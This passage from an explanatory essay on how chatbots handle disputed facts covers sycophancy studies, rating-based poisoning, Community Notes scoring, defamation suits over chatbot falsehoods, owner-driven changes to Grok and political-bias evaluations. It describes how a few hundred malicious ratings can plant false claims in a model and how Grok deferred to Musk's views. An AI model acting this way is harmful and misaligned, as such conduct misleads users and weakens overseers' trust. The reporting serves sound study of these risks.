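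When the user and the source backed different wrong answers, the models more often chose the source's answer. But the source was only described in the prompt. Most models also shifted their answers nearly as much when a user reported a search result as when the search tool returned it. The firm's manager could therefore write that the regulator had found the wells clean, and a model that didn't open the report might accept the claim.

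The trade-off between sycophancy and stubbornness may not be inevitable. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026), GPT-5 scored low on both, with one exception, although the test used only two example questions. Simple instructions can have side effects, however. *FIGS* (2026) reports that telling eight current models to put accuracy first made all of them less sycophantic but seven of them colder.

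### False claims from a few raters

Ratings can spread a false claim to everyone who uses a model, whereas winning an argument with a chatbot changes only that conversation. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that people with ordinary accounts, who can only write prompts and rate the replies, could insert false claims into a model trained on that feedback. A few hundred ratings were enough to change a small open model's answers to multiple-choice questions about an imaginary animal and about financial news. The model's general abilities hardly changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

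The number of malicious ratings mattered much more than their share of all ratings, as is also true of documents that plant a trigger during pretraining. Thousands of honest ratings on other subjects gave little protection because they did not contradict the false claim.

The effect was far weaker when the model answered in its own words. Even after training on 10,000 ratings, half of them malicious, it repeated the false claim in only 16 percent of answers. Commercial developers may also filter feedback in ways that the researchers could not test. The study shows that malicious ratings could introduce false claims into a chatbot, but it gives no evidence that anyone has done this to a commercial one.

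The researchers found it easier to strengthen something the model already tended to do than to replace what it knew. If this holds more widely, the firm would have trouble making a chatbot deny the leak, but might more easily get it to favour one of the two explanations for the arsenic.

### Means, medians and dishonest raters

A developer can limit each rater's influence by combining ratings with the median, the middle value, instead of the mean. Suppose five people rate how much attention the wells deserve on a scale from 0 to 10, and their answers are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The mean and the median are both 4. If the person who answered 6 reports 10 instead, the mean rises to 4.8 but the median stays at 4. She could move the median only by reporting a number below 4, which would take it further from what she wants, so she has no reason to lie.

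The median fails once a bloc has a majority. If the people whose honest ratings are 4, 5 and 6 all report 10, the median is 10. One person with enough false accounts can do the same. Adding four accounts that report 10 to the original five honest ratings would raise the median to 6, and adding six would raise it to 10. With thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, the median is whatever the majority chose.

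Raters may also care about something other than the result, such as whether the system selects their own report. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) studies a setting where raters benefit from being selected. They converge on one number because each hopes to be the median, and nobody reports an honest opinion.

Training is more complicated still, because an answer has many features, such as its length, tone and coverage of the wells. Kleine Buening and colleagues studied whether training can be strategyproof, meaning that honesty is every rater's best choice whatever the others do. They proved that two existing methods are not. With one of them, a single rater who exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

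They also proved that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with *k* raters delivers at most 1/*k* of the average satisfaction that the best policy would achieve. The proof uses the classic voting theorem that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter's preferences or always choose between the same two options.

Their alternative doesn't guarantee that raters can never gain by lying. It estimates how much each rater values each feature and takes the median for each feature. To allow for errors in the estimates, it chooses the policy that does best under the worst plausible values. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons she has judged, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve it. With enough raters and comparisons, the result approaches the best policy.

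This guarantee depends on assumptions that would often fail in practice. The model must be able to vary every feature independently, but in a short answer about the spill, more words on the wells mean fewer on the river. Every rater must judge a wide range of examples, which suits paid staff better than strangers who click once. The guarantee also covers only people acting alone, so it would not stop the firm's 50 employees from acting together. Even if everyone is honest, the method trains the model to satisfy the raters, who may be wrong about the arsenic.

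### How Community Notes works

Bridging deals with blocs more directly, by scoring content by how much approval it gets from people who usually disagree with each other. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X. Users write short notes that add context to posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if its score is high enough.

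The program fits a model to all the ratings. *Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the system's original name, explains the formula, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives a recent version:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how lenient a particular rater is. The viewpoint terms, f_u for the rater and f_n for the note, raise the prediction when the rater and note are on the same side. The program infers who is on which side from who tends to agree with whom. The note's intercept, i_n, measures approval that viewpoint and leniency don't explain. X shows a note if its intercept is at least 0.40, labels it "not helpful" at −0.08 or below, and labels it "needs more ratings" in between.

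Suppose a "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0, μ is 0.3, and all raters are equally lenient, so i_u is zero for every rater. Residents have a viewpoint of +1, and the firm's supporters have a viewpoint of −1.

| Note | Residents' average | Supporters' average | Intercept | Note's viewpoint | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm poisoned the wells | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | No |
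| A laboratory found raised arsenic in the wells; the cause is disputed | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Yes |

For the first note, the accusation, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.0 for residents and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for supporters. If 90 residents and 10 supporters voted, the accusation would average 0.90 and the cautious note 0.88, so a simple vote would favour the accusation. In this simplified example, the accusation's intercept stays at 0.2 however many more residents vote.

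The real program also penalises large terms, with a penalty five times heavier for intercepts than for viewpoints. It therefore attributes approval to shared viewpoint where it can, which makes the 0.40 threshold harder to reach.

However, the program defines a "side" crudely. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X uses only one viewpoint dimension to avoid fitting noise. If that dimension mostly captures national politics, the mine's employees will be spread along it, and the program will treat their shared approval of a note as agreement between opponents.

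X has added other defences. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), a study of coordinated manipulation, lists a check for groups that rate together and a waiting period in which provisionally helpful notes gather more ratings. People still try to manipulate Community Notes. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to the publication's investigation of a pro-Conservative influence operation there.

### Few notes, late notes and doubtful notes

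Most notes never appear. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), raters reached a consensus on 11.5 percent of notes, and the other 88.5 percent remained at "needs more ratings". Some of these received fewer than the required five ratings, and others were not approved by a wide enough range of raters.

The Community Notes that do appear on X are usually late. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) cites an average delay of more than 24 hours, and research showing that most misleading posts with an accurate note never display it. Contributors whose notes rarely appear are more likely to stop writing them. NewsGuard examined false election claims on X before the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found 93.1 percent of them unflagged, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election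 falsehoods, study says* (2026).

However, people across the political spectrum generally trust these notes more than labels from professional fact-checkers. The two are not entirely separate, because the volunteers who write the notes often cite fact-checkers.

Trust doesn't establish accuracy, which is harder to measure. *Fact-check? True!* (2026) examined 968 posts with a displayed note and found that Grok, the chatbot built into X, had judged 152 of them (15.7 percent) true. More than half of the notes on those posts called the central claim false, so in each of those cases either Grok or the note was wrong. At least 58 of the posts carried a note that did not dispute the central claim. Such a note can still be useful, since a true post may leave out something important. Another AI model classified the notes and no human checked its work, so these figures show where to look for errors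 but do not give an error rate.

AI systems now also write many of the notes. Indicator reports that eight bots write half of them, and DiResta (2026) found in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X runs the six dominant ones. Using bots could reduce the delay, and human raters still help decide which notes are shown. But a company that writes the notes, designs the scoring and owns the network has a lot of influence over which corrections people see.

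### When one side rejects the truth

The most serious objection to bridging is that either side can block a true claim. Suppose a court establishes, on excellent evidence, that the leak reached the wells. If the firm's supporters rate every note about this as unhelpful, the notes' intercepts stay at 0.2 and X never shows them. More evidence will not help unless it changes those ratings, and a side that understands the system has a reason to rate every unwelcome note as unhelpful. A false claim can also pass easily if it makes both sides look good.

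DiResta, who has supported Community Notes since 2022, writes that belief in rigged elections has become an article of faith in Donald Trump's movement. A note correcting such a claim may need approval from people who believe it. This may partly explain the low figure NewsGuard found, although some notes may have been missing because nobody wrote them or they came too late.

X can leave a post without a note, but a chatbot has to answer when someone asks about the wells. If its developer trained it to include only what both sides approve, the firm could keep the arsenic finding out of its answer by refusing to approve it.

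Bridging is more useful when agreement is the goal. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project that used it to find statements that both Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders supported. A developer could use it to choose between the words "leak" and "disaster", and leave the question of where the arsenic came from to people who can interpret a laboratory report.

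## What have AI companies done when owners, governments and litigants demanded changes?

AI companies have corrected some real errors under pressure. They have also hidden errors instead of correcting them, and at least one gave a complainant a say over much more than the error. Litigants, owners and governments can go straight to the people who control the model, so they don't need to influence it by publishing text or rating answers. Outsiders can usually see the demand and test the chatbot afterwards, but they seldom learn what the company changed.

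### The man who wasn't at the riot

Robby Starbuck is an American conservative activist who campaigns against companies' diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. In August 2024, during his campaign against Harley-Davidson, an X account that he says belonged to a dealership posted a screenshot from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, linking him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck says he was at home in Tennessee that day. When he questioned the chatbot himself, it added that he had been arrested for a misdemeanour, although he had never faced criminal charges.

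Starbuck says in his complaint, *Starbuck v Meta* (2025), that he asked the chatbot what a company should do about such an error. Its recommendations included an apology, a correction, an investigation and compensation. On the day he found the error, he put these demands to Meta's executives in a public post and to its chief legal officer in a lawyer's letter, but he says the false story then grew.

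| Date | The chatbot's answers about him | Meta's response by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2024 | He was at the riot and faced a misdemeanour charge | None yet |
| 8–12 August 2024 | He filmed inside the Capitol and shared the footage with investigators | An investigation |
| December 2024 | Photos and videos showed him at the riot | Unspecified "enhancements"; matter closed |
| April 2025, in writing | "Sorry, I can't help you with this request right now" | A block on answers about him |
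| April 2025, by voice | He pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct and promoted Holocaust denial | The same block, which did not stop the voice feature |

Four days after the letter, Facebook emailed him from its support address, suggesting that he contact "the party responsible for posting the content". Facebook had designed that reply for complaints about other people's posts, but Meta's own product had generated this content.

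The block on written answers was also easy to get around. When Starbuck asked who was credited with changing DEI policies at IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply, the chatbot named him, and its next answer repeated the claim that he was at the riot. Some of the worst voice answers, such as one suggesting that the authorities consider taking away his children, came after he asked leading questions about his fitness as a father. But a colleague had already heard the chatbot falsely claim that he had pleaded guilty.

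Meta could easily have checked the main claim. Users who asked ChatGPT and Grok about it got answers that rejected it and cited sources including a public database of more than 1,500 people prosecuted over the riot. Meta's lawyer replied that other AI tools had given answers similar to Meta AI's. Starbuck suspects that those tools had learned from Meta's falsehoods, but a few days is too short for that to happen through training, though a chatbot with web access might have found the screenshots.

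### From plaintiff to adviser

Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 for more than $5 million. *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised publicly and admitted that the company's fix "didn't address the underlying problem". The two sides settled that August, so no court tested the details of the complaint. As part of the settlement, Starbuck began advising Meta on reducing hallucinations and political bias in its AI. *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* (Duffy) reports that Meta would not say whether it was paying him or had other such advisers.

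The false claim that Starbuck was arrested and the chatbot's politics are separate problems. Starbuck knew where he had been on 6 January, and the public record supported him. But he is a campaigner with a position on diversity programmes, and being the victim of a false claim gave him no special knowledge of how a chatbot should describe them. The demands in his first letter did not mention political bias. The settlement therefore resembles a developer correcting the volume of the mining spill and then asking the mining firm to advise on how the chatbot describes pollution.

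The lawsuit may not be the only reason Meta appointed Starbuck, since the company may already have been inclined to give influence to someone with his views. Earlier in April 2025, Meta had written that all leading language models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics because of the text available on the internet. It had also replaced its policy chief with Kaplan, a prominent Republican, and ended its partnerships with outside fact-checkers.

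Starbuck said in Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim* that he would continue "as a voice for conservatives" and wanted Meta to use the best training materials. He told critics that his role was to make AI fair for everyone, whatever their views. Eric Bloem of the Human Rights Campaign Foundation, an LGBT rights group, accused him in PinkNews' *New anti-DEI Meta AI advisor Robby Starbuck* (2025) of spreading disinformation and denying that transgender people exist.

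Starbuck's appointment as an adviser does not by itself amount to capture, because an adviser does not control the product. Meta could take his advice on some points, reject it on others, and ask his opponents for theirs. But outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because neither he nor Meta has published what he recommended or what Meta changed. Starbuck's interest is public, as a paid editor's must be on Wikipedia, but Wikipedia also lets anyone read each edit the paid editor makes.

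### The lawsuits against Google

In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google for $15 million over false statements by its chatbots. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) notes that the errors largely differed from those in the Meta case, so a perfect correction at Meta would hardly have helped him with Google. According to PPC Land, a Google spokesman said the claims mostly concerned mistakes by Bard, an earlier chatbot, and that the company had addressed those mistakes in 2023.

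That reply doesn't fit the dates in the case. Adams's (2026) ruling in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* lists 22 answers on which the suit rests, all from between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations of sexual assault and a claim that Starbuck had pleaded guilty to a shooting. Starbuck had sent two letters to Google's legal department before the first of these answers. Google has not argued that any of them are true.

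On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the suit. She found only that he could conceivably prove that Google had defamed him. The two sides can now demand evidence from each other.

Some of Starbuck's evidence is weak. He alleges that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him, and that Google engineered its chatbot to harm people whose politics its executives disliked. Both claims came from the chatbot. A chatbot normally has no access to such a count, and a sycophantic one will readily confirm a user's suspicions. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a chatbot he otherwise described as constantly producing falsehoods. Adams accepted both allegations for now, because at this stage a judge must draw inferences in the plaintiff's favour.

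Starbuck's letters may matter more because, as a public figure, he must prove that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored whether they were. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Walters, a radio host, partly because he had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known the answer would probably be false. A developer that has received a specific complaint will find that defence harder to use. Developers therefore have a good reason to read complaints, but also a reason to block every answer about anyone who complains, including answers that are true and unflattering.

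James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is also suing Google over the AI summaries shown with its search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), one summary stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia". Keene says that the Wikipedia article contained no such claim, and that false summaries were still appearing in September 2026. If he is right, he could not have fixed the problem by correcting Wikipedia, because the error was not in the article.

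### The European right to accurate data

Europeans can also seek corrections without proving what a company knew. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer also included his real home town and the right number of sons. When he complained, OpenAI sent him a standard reply. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the answer and adjust the model to give accurate results about him, and it suggested a fine.

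OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, which could not yet search the web. noyb had already conceded that the new version might be less likely to repeat the story. But search helps only when the chatbot uses it and finds something relevant, and there may be little online about a private person.

noyb had also argued that Norway should handle the case itself, because OpenAI's Irish office made no real decisions and the Irish regulator was slow to act. The Irish regulator took the lead anyway by June 2025, according to noyb's record of the case, which still listed it as pending about ten months after filing.

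An earlier complaint was about ChatGPT repeatedly getting a public figure's birthday wrong. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because this was not technically possible, noyb said in The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024). Regulators have had little success in forcing changes. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several GDPR violations, but a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

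### Why a false fact is hard to remove

A language model has no entry on Holmen that an OpenAI employee could correct. When someone asks who he is, it generates text that reads like a biography, and if its training data contained little about him, it fills the gaps with details common in such texts. A man described as coming from a quiet town and having "gained attention" has often been involved in a crime, so the model can invent a murder that no document reported. Deleting documents about Holmen from the training data would leave even less information to contradict the story.

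Other errors come from the training text, like the extra zero in the newspaper's report on the mining spill. Every way of removing such an error is imperfect, because the weights that hold it also hold other facts.

A developer can remove the report and train the model again, which is slow and misses any copies of the report. It can train the existing model further on correct answers, as noyb wanted. This may correct the answer to a direct question but not to an indirect one, and may alter answers about other spills. It can also try to change only the weights most involved in the error. In 2023 the computer scientists Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested this method and recovered the supposedly deleted facts 38 percent of the time.

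Filtering out a person's name is faster, but it blocks accurate information about them as well as false claims. ChatGPT once generated the false claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed the bribery. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write his name, which prevented it from repeating the false claim but also from identifying him as the whistleblower.

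A correction that works for most phrasings of a question still leaves some errors. If 100,000 people ask about Starbuck in various ways, and a developer cuts the rate of false answers from 30 percent to 0.5 percent, 500 people will still read that he is a criminal. To find the remaining errors, the developer would have to test indirect questions and the voice feature as well.

### Grok and its owner

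Elon Musk controls xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, so he can have its answers changed without suing anyone. Outsiders know a good deal about how this works because he often complains in public and xAI publishes Grok's system prompts. In May 2025, xAI promised to publish the prompts after Grok kept bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update*.

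That summer, Grok told a user that the American right had been responsible for more political violence than the left since 2016. Musk said it was "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By 6 July xAI had added instructions telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On controversial questions, Grok was to look for sources representing all parties.

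The advice to look for sources from every side is good, and the requirement to substantiate claims is a real limit. But the instruction about the media lowers the standing of a whole class of sources. Wikipedia's editors do something similar when they deprecate a newspaper, but they debate each newspaper in public and cite its record.

The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. FlowingData (2025) reports that by 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of them had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. An instruction in a system prompt can evidently shift answers in a direction nobody requested. Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes brought Grok back closer to neutral.

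The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that Grok, when asked again about political violence, said instead that the left had been associated with more incidents since 2016. Most published counts for those years show the opposite, so the owner's complaint seems to have replaced a sound answer with a worse one. The question about the biggest threat to Western civilisation has no correct answer. Grok first named misinformation, Musk objected, and a later version named falling birth rates, one of his favourite concerns. A neutral chatbot would have described several views in both cases, and given the evidence more weight on political violence.

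In the same week, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed, among other things, an instruction telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison could not find that line in xAI's published prompt history. He pointed out that the company was updating the public copy by hand and recommended automating the updates. A published prompt is useful only if it is the one the chatbot receives, and even then it does not show changes in training.

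Grok's next version, Grok 4, sometimes deferred to Musk without being told to. When users asked for its opinion, it reasoned that a chatbot has none, and then searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI treated this as a fault and, according to The Decoder (2025), told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This was a good correction, and anyone could read it. But Musk can still change the instructions, and in Timoneda's tests in 2026, Grok's behaviour shifted again between two releases.

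### The American order on "woke AI"

As customers, governments can put pressure on AI companies. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that restricts which language models federal agencies may buy. One of its examples was a real error from 2024, when Google's image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the founders of the United States. Google had already admitted the fault and suspended the feature.

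The order sets two requirements. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

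In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply this, and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Vendors must supply documents such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report answers that break the two principles. Agencies can ask for more, including details of bias tests, but should avoid demanding a model's weights. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model.

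Supporters can cite evidence that the models were slanted. Meta had said this of the whole industry, including its own models. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats tended to see the answers as left-leaning. The study measured perceived slant, not accuracy, so it has the same limits as the studies of Wikipedia's slant. Still, a government that serves citizens of both parties has good reason not to buy a chatbot that half of them consider partisan.

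Critics object that the buyer is defining the truth. The first requirement would suit almost any encyclopedia, but the second gives examples of dogma from only one side. The order prohibits agencies from buying AI "infused with partisan bias or ideological agendas such as critical race theory", and Duffy notes that experts expect it to be hard to decide what counts as bias. The order also lists "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI. If an official asked a chatbot whether black applicants get fewer job interviews than equally qualified white ones, the first requirement would oblige it to say yes, because experiments with matched applications have repeatedly found that they do. But a vendor worried about its contract might prefer a vaguer answer.

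The guidance reduces this risk by relying mostly on documents and not prescribing particular answers, so an agency that followed it carefully could use it to demand better evidence from vendors. But the documents go to the buyer, and the public has no right to see all of them. Vendors may also find it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain a separate government version, and the purchasing rule would then change what ordinary users read. Several companies published tests of political even-handedness in the months after the order, but they had other reasons to do so, and nobody has shown how much of the change in their models the order caused.

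### China's rules for chatbots

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer chatbots to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that could undermine state power or national unity. The same rules tell companies to make answers more accurate, which will sometimes conflict with these political duties.

A technical standard issued in February 2024 turned these duties into tests. Each company has to keep a list of at least 500 questions that its chatbot should refuse, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of those tested. The company also has to keep a second list of at least 500 questions that the chatbot should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5 percent. The second list has to cover subjects such as China's political system and history. A company therefore has to train its chatbot to give acceptable answers about politics rather than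 refuse every political question.

The researchers Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36 percent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3 percent. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. Training text shaped by state media and censorship might explain part of this, as Waight and colleagues' experiments suggest. But whether a model came from China made more difference than whether the question was in Chinese or English, which suggests that the developers' decisions, and probably the rules behind them, also contributed.

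The Chinese rules go much further than the American order. They cover every public chatbot, apply before its release and require loyalty to one set of political values, whereas an American company can ignore the order if it is willing to lose federal customers. In both countries, the government is an interested party, because many of the answers it wants to influence are about its own conduct. Users can notice when a Chinese chatbot refuses a question, but if it answers and leaves out relevant facts, they would need another source to know that anything was missing.

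## Can a neutrality rule like Wikipedia's be built into a model?

Developers can train a model to describe both sides of a dispute about values in fair language, and the leading models already score well on this. Due weight is much harder to build in, because it depends on what reliable sources contain, and somebody has to decide which sources are reliable.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

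OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains a written rule that resembles Wikipedia's. Under this rule, a model should answer a factual question from reliable sources and emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, social norms and different cultures' views without taking a stance. It should still say that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, are wrong. When a subject has several significant views, the model should give the best arguments for each and divide its attention according to how widely people accept each view and how good its evidence is.

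This rule separates disputed values from disputed facts, but its two measures of weight can conflict. Suppose new tests persuade 19 of 20 hydrologists that the leak reached the wells, while 40 percent of the public still doubts it. A chatbot would give the doubters 40 percent of the space if it went by public acceptance, but only about 5 percent if it went by expert opinion. Wikipedia avoids this conflict by counting only reliable sources, whereas the Spec leaves open whose acceptance matters.

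OpenAI also treats refusing to discuss a controversial subject as taking sides, because refusing favours the account that is already dominant. Meta's block on answers about Starbuck would have broken such a rule.

Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can switch the neutrality off. In one of the Spec's examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model should comply even though the user may not know about the instruction. The mining firm could therefore run a chatbot on its own website that argues the firm's case. In ChatGPT, OpenAI does not want outside customisation to introduce biases or omissions that would stop users from forming informed opinions.

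On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the approach to contested questions has probably changed little. The arsenic in the wells is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

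Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the company's general-access models but not all of its specialised ones. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training and also has Claude generate training data from it.

Anthropic has put more specific rules about politics in Claude's system prompt. According to Fortune (2025), Claude is supposed to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, use neutral terms, and be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view so accurately that the people who hold it accept the description. These rules would help a chatbot choose between "leak" and "disaster", but none of them helps it determine when a dispute has a factual answer.

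### What the bias tests measure

Anthropic tests Claude with pairs of opposing requests that combine common kinds of task with a range of political topics, according to its *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one request asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other asks it to argue that the law weakens healthcare. Another model grades whether the two answers are equally detailed and engaged. The test also covers how well the answers deal with opposing perspectives and how often the model refuses, because a model that refused every request would still treat both sides the same.

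In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. By October 2026, Anthropic was reporting 99 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result. It ran 36 pairs of its own through Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a grader from outside Anthropic judged 34 to 36 of them even-handed. This is consistent with a high score, but 36 pairs are too few to confirm 99 percent, since a model that failed 5 percent of the time would still pass all 36 about one time in six.

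The score also depends on what the grader counts as even-handed. Anthropic used Claude to grade the 2025 answers, so it checked 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer was helpful and neutral in tone but did not do what the user had asked. A user who asked for an argument and got a polite acknowledgement would probably call that unequal treatment.

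Symmetry is a good standard for disputes about values, but it can be a bad one for facts. The healthcare pair involves both, since whether more people gained insurance is a fact and whether this was worth the cost is partly a value judgment. A pair about the mine might consist of one request to explain why the leak reached the wells and another to explain why it didn't. Two equally good answers would have been fair before the new tests, but a careful model would now warn the user that the second explanation has little support, and a grader looking for equal treatment might mark that answer down. Training a model to score well on such pairs would therefore teach it false balance.

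Anthropic tests some factual questions separately. Before the 2026 American midterm elections, it gave its models more than 600 prompts on subjects such as candidates, voting procedures and election dates to see whether they searched the web. A model can pass by looking for current information, regardless of how it handles two sources that disagree.

OpenAI, which has its own measure of political bias, said in October 2025 that GPT-5 had shown less bias than any of its previous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). That comparison shows progress but not how much bias is left. An overall score also doesn't distinguish taking sides on values from reporting a fact that one side dislikes. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreement on how to define or measure political bias.

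### Giving a model Wikipedia's policy

A more direct method is to show a model the text of the neutral point of view policy and ask the model to apply it. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues did this in *Seeing Like an AI* (2026) with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral Medium. They used Wikipedia passages from 2004 to 2019 that editors had rewritten because the wording was biased. Each model had to label 300 passages, half of them the biased originals and half the editors' replacements, as "biased" or "neutral".

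Some of the researchers' instructions gave only a minimal definition of neutrality, some gave Wikipedia's own wording, and some added details about the kinds of biased language in the collection. The researchers tried each version with and without ten labelled examples.

The best combination was right 64 percent of the time and the average was 58 percent, where guessing would give 50. Neither Wikipedia's wording nor the examples made a significant difference to accuracy, and getting the models to reason before answering did not help.

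The models also differed in their errors. GPT-3.5 called 83 percent of the passages biased when given no examples, Mistral Medium called too many neutral, and GPT-4 erred about equally in both directions. Their explanations suggested that they relied on simple cues such as strongly subjective adjectives. Such a model would probably flag "reckless disaster", but it could miss a plain sentence that treats the firm's account of the arsenic as settled.

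These error rates would make the models useless for flagging biased text. On average, they correctly classified 63 percent of the biased passages and 53 percent of the neutral ones. If a developer used them to check 1,000 passages, 50 of them biased, the models would flag about 32 biased passages and 447 neutral ones, so roughly 14 of every 15 warnings would be false.

The label counted as correct was one Wikipedia editor's judgment, which another editor might have reversed. People find such tasks hard too. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people correctly picked out the biased word in a sentence only 37 percent of the time.

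GPT-4 was better at rewriting biased passages than models were at spotting them. It removed 79 percent of the words the editors had removed. But it also corrected grammar, changed the style and added words, although the researchers had asked for minimal changes and the editors had mostly just cut words.

Paid online raters, who did not know who had written which text, judged GPT-4's rewrite more neutral than the editor's 70 percent of the time and more fluent 61 percent of the time. The researchers thought that GPT-4 had sometimes applied the policy more thoroughly than the editor, but suspected that its extra polish had also influenced the raters. That polish is a risk when a fact is contested, because a model that adds a clause about the regulator is more likely to introduce an error than an editor who deletes "reckless", and somebody then has to check the clause.

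All three models are now old, and the version of GPT-4 dates from January 2024. Current models may detect loaded language much more reliably, so 64 percent is not a reliable measure of what they can do. But the experiment covered only wording. A model that detects loaded language better would still need the contents of the twelve sources on the spill to judge due weight.

### Training a model to write neutral answers

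Developers can also train a model on examples of neutral writing. In *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) needed only 300 examples. The team, from Google and Google DeepMind, had four writers of different backgrounds read Wikipedia's neutrality policy, research controversial American topics, and write questions and answers about them. The writers criticised one another's drafts and deliberately made some answers one-sided.

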